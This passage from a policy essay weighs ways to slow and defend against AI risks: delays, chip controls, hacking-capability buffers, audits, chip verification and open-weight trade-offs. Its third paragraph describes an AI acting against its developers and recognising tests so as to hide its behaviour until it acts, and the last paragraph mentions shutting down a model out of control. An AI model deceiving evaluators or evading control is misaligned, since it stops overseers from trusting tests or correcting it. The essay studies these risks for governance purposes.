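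Toner explains why the delay can't be permanent by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Similarly, an AI ability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. She therefore supports short delays, and thinks chip controls are more useful for limiting who can build the most advanced models than for keeping a particular ability from terrorists.

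The buffer is short. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models lag by about eight months, while Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for open-weight models was three months. In August 2026, IFP estimated that the United States had about four months to prepare for Chinese organisations having widespread access to a model like Claude Mythos. That time is almost over, and most of the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software still have no recorded patch. IFP also estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. At that rate, the best models become about three times as capable at hacking during an eight-month buffer, so defenders have to start a new round of work before they finish the current one.

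Toner acknowledges that the plan works much less well against an AI that acts against its developers, because people have long experience of adapting to misused tools but none of adapting to machines smarter than they are. Each step of the plan is harder. An outbreak leaves traces in sewage, while a model that recognises tests may show nothing unusual until it acts. There is also no equivalent of a respirator that works whatever the threat turns out to be. Pacing AI research would gain time, but it is unclear how much would be enough. Nobody knows how to tell when research on controlling AI is finished, whereas officials can count the buildings with clean air.

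### Where the measures help each other

Audits make agreements easier to check because inspectors abroad would need much the same access rules, sealed test environments and trained staff that auditors need at home. However, Brundage and colleagues say that their two highest levels of assurance aren't feasible yet. Verification could also replace some restrictions. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how its customers use exported chips, it might not have to ban sales to whole countries.

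Restricting a technology gives defenders time, and there is less need to restrict it once defences are good. IFP argues that if important software had been secure and quick to patch, the US government might not have needed to restrict Mythos. Spending on defence is therefore attractive even to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, because it reduces both the harm from an attack and the pressure for drastic rules.

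### Where they conflict

Open weights and access control are the hardest to reconcile. A developer can't check who uses a model that anyone can download, but a defender whom no company approves may have only open models to work with. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that keeping dangerous abilities scarce for long would require governments to control open-weight releases and even paid access to capable models. They want supporters of such controls to say where they would stop.

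A reasonable answer is to lift each restriction once a particular defence is in place. A company could hold back a model that finds software flaws until the main flaws have patches. This works for software, where the wait might be months. For a biological design tool that could help make a virus more dangerous, the same rule would keep the tool closed for many years, because the defence is clean air and respirators almost everywhere. Scientists, including some who work on vaccines, would lose a lot in that time.

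Secrecy also conflicts with audits. One of the 2030 targets that Monrad and colleagues set for DNA screening is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that attackers shouldn't be able to find out which suppliers have weak checks. An auditor who published a ranking of suppliers would reveal this. The auditor could instead send full results to the supplier and a regulator, and publish only industry totals. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for AI companies, with full reports for boards and sometimes regulators, and shorter versions for the public. But customers can't avoid a careless supplier if they don't know which one it is, so the regulator has to be willing to punish it.

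To keep audits up to date, Brundage and colleagues would examine slow-changing things such as a company's management periodically, repeat some checks after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically. That would catch more problems, but it would also give outsiders a constant flow of sensitive information that thieves and governments might want.

Verification equipment creates a similar risk on a larger scale. Baker and colleagues warn that it could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power, especially if the same device can both monitor chips and shut them down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, but this would delay shutting down a model already out of control.
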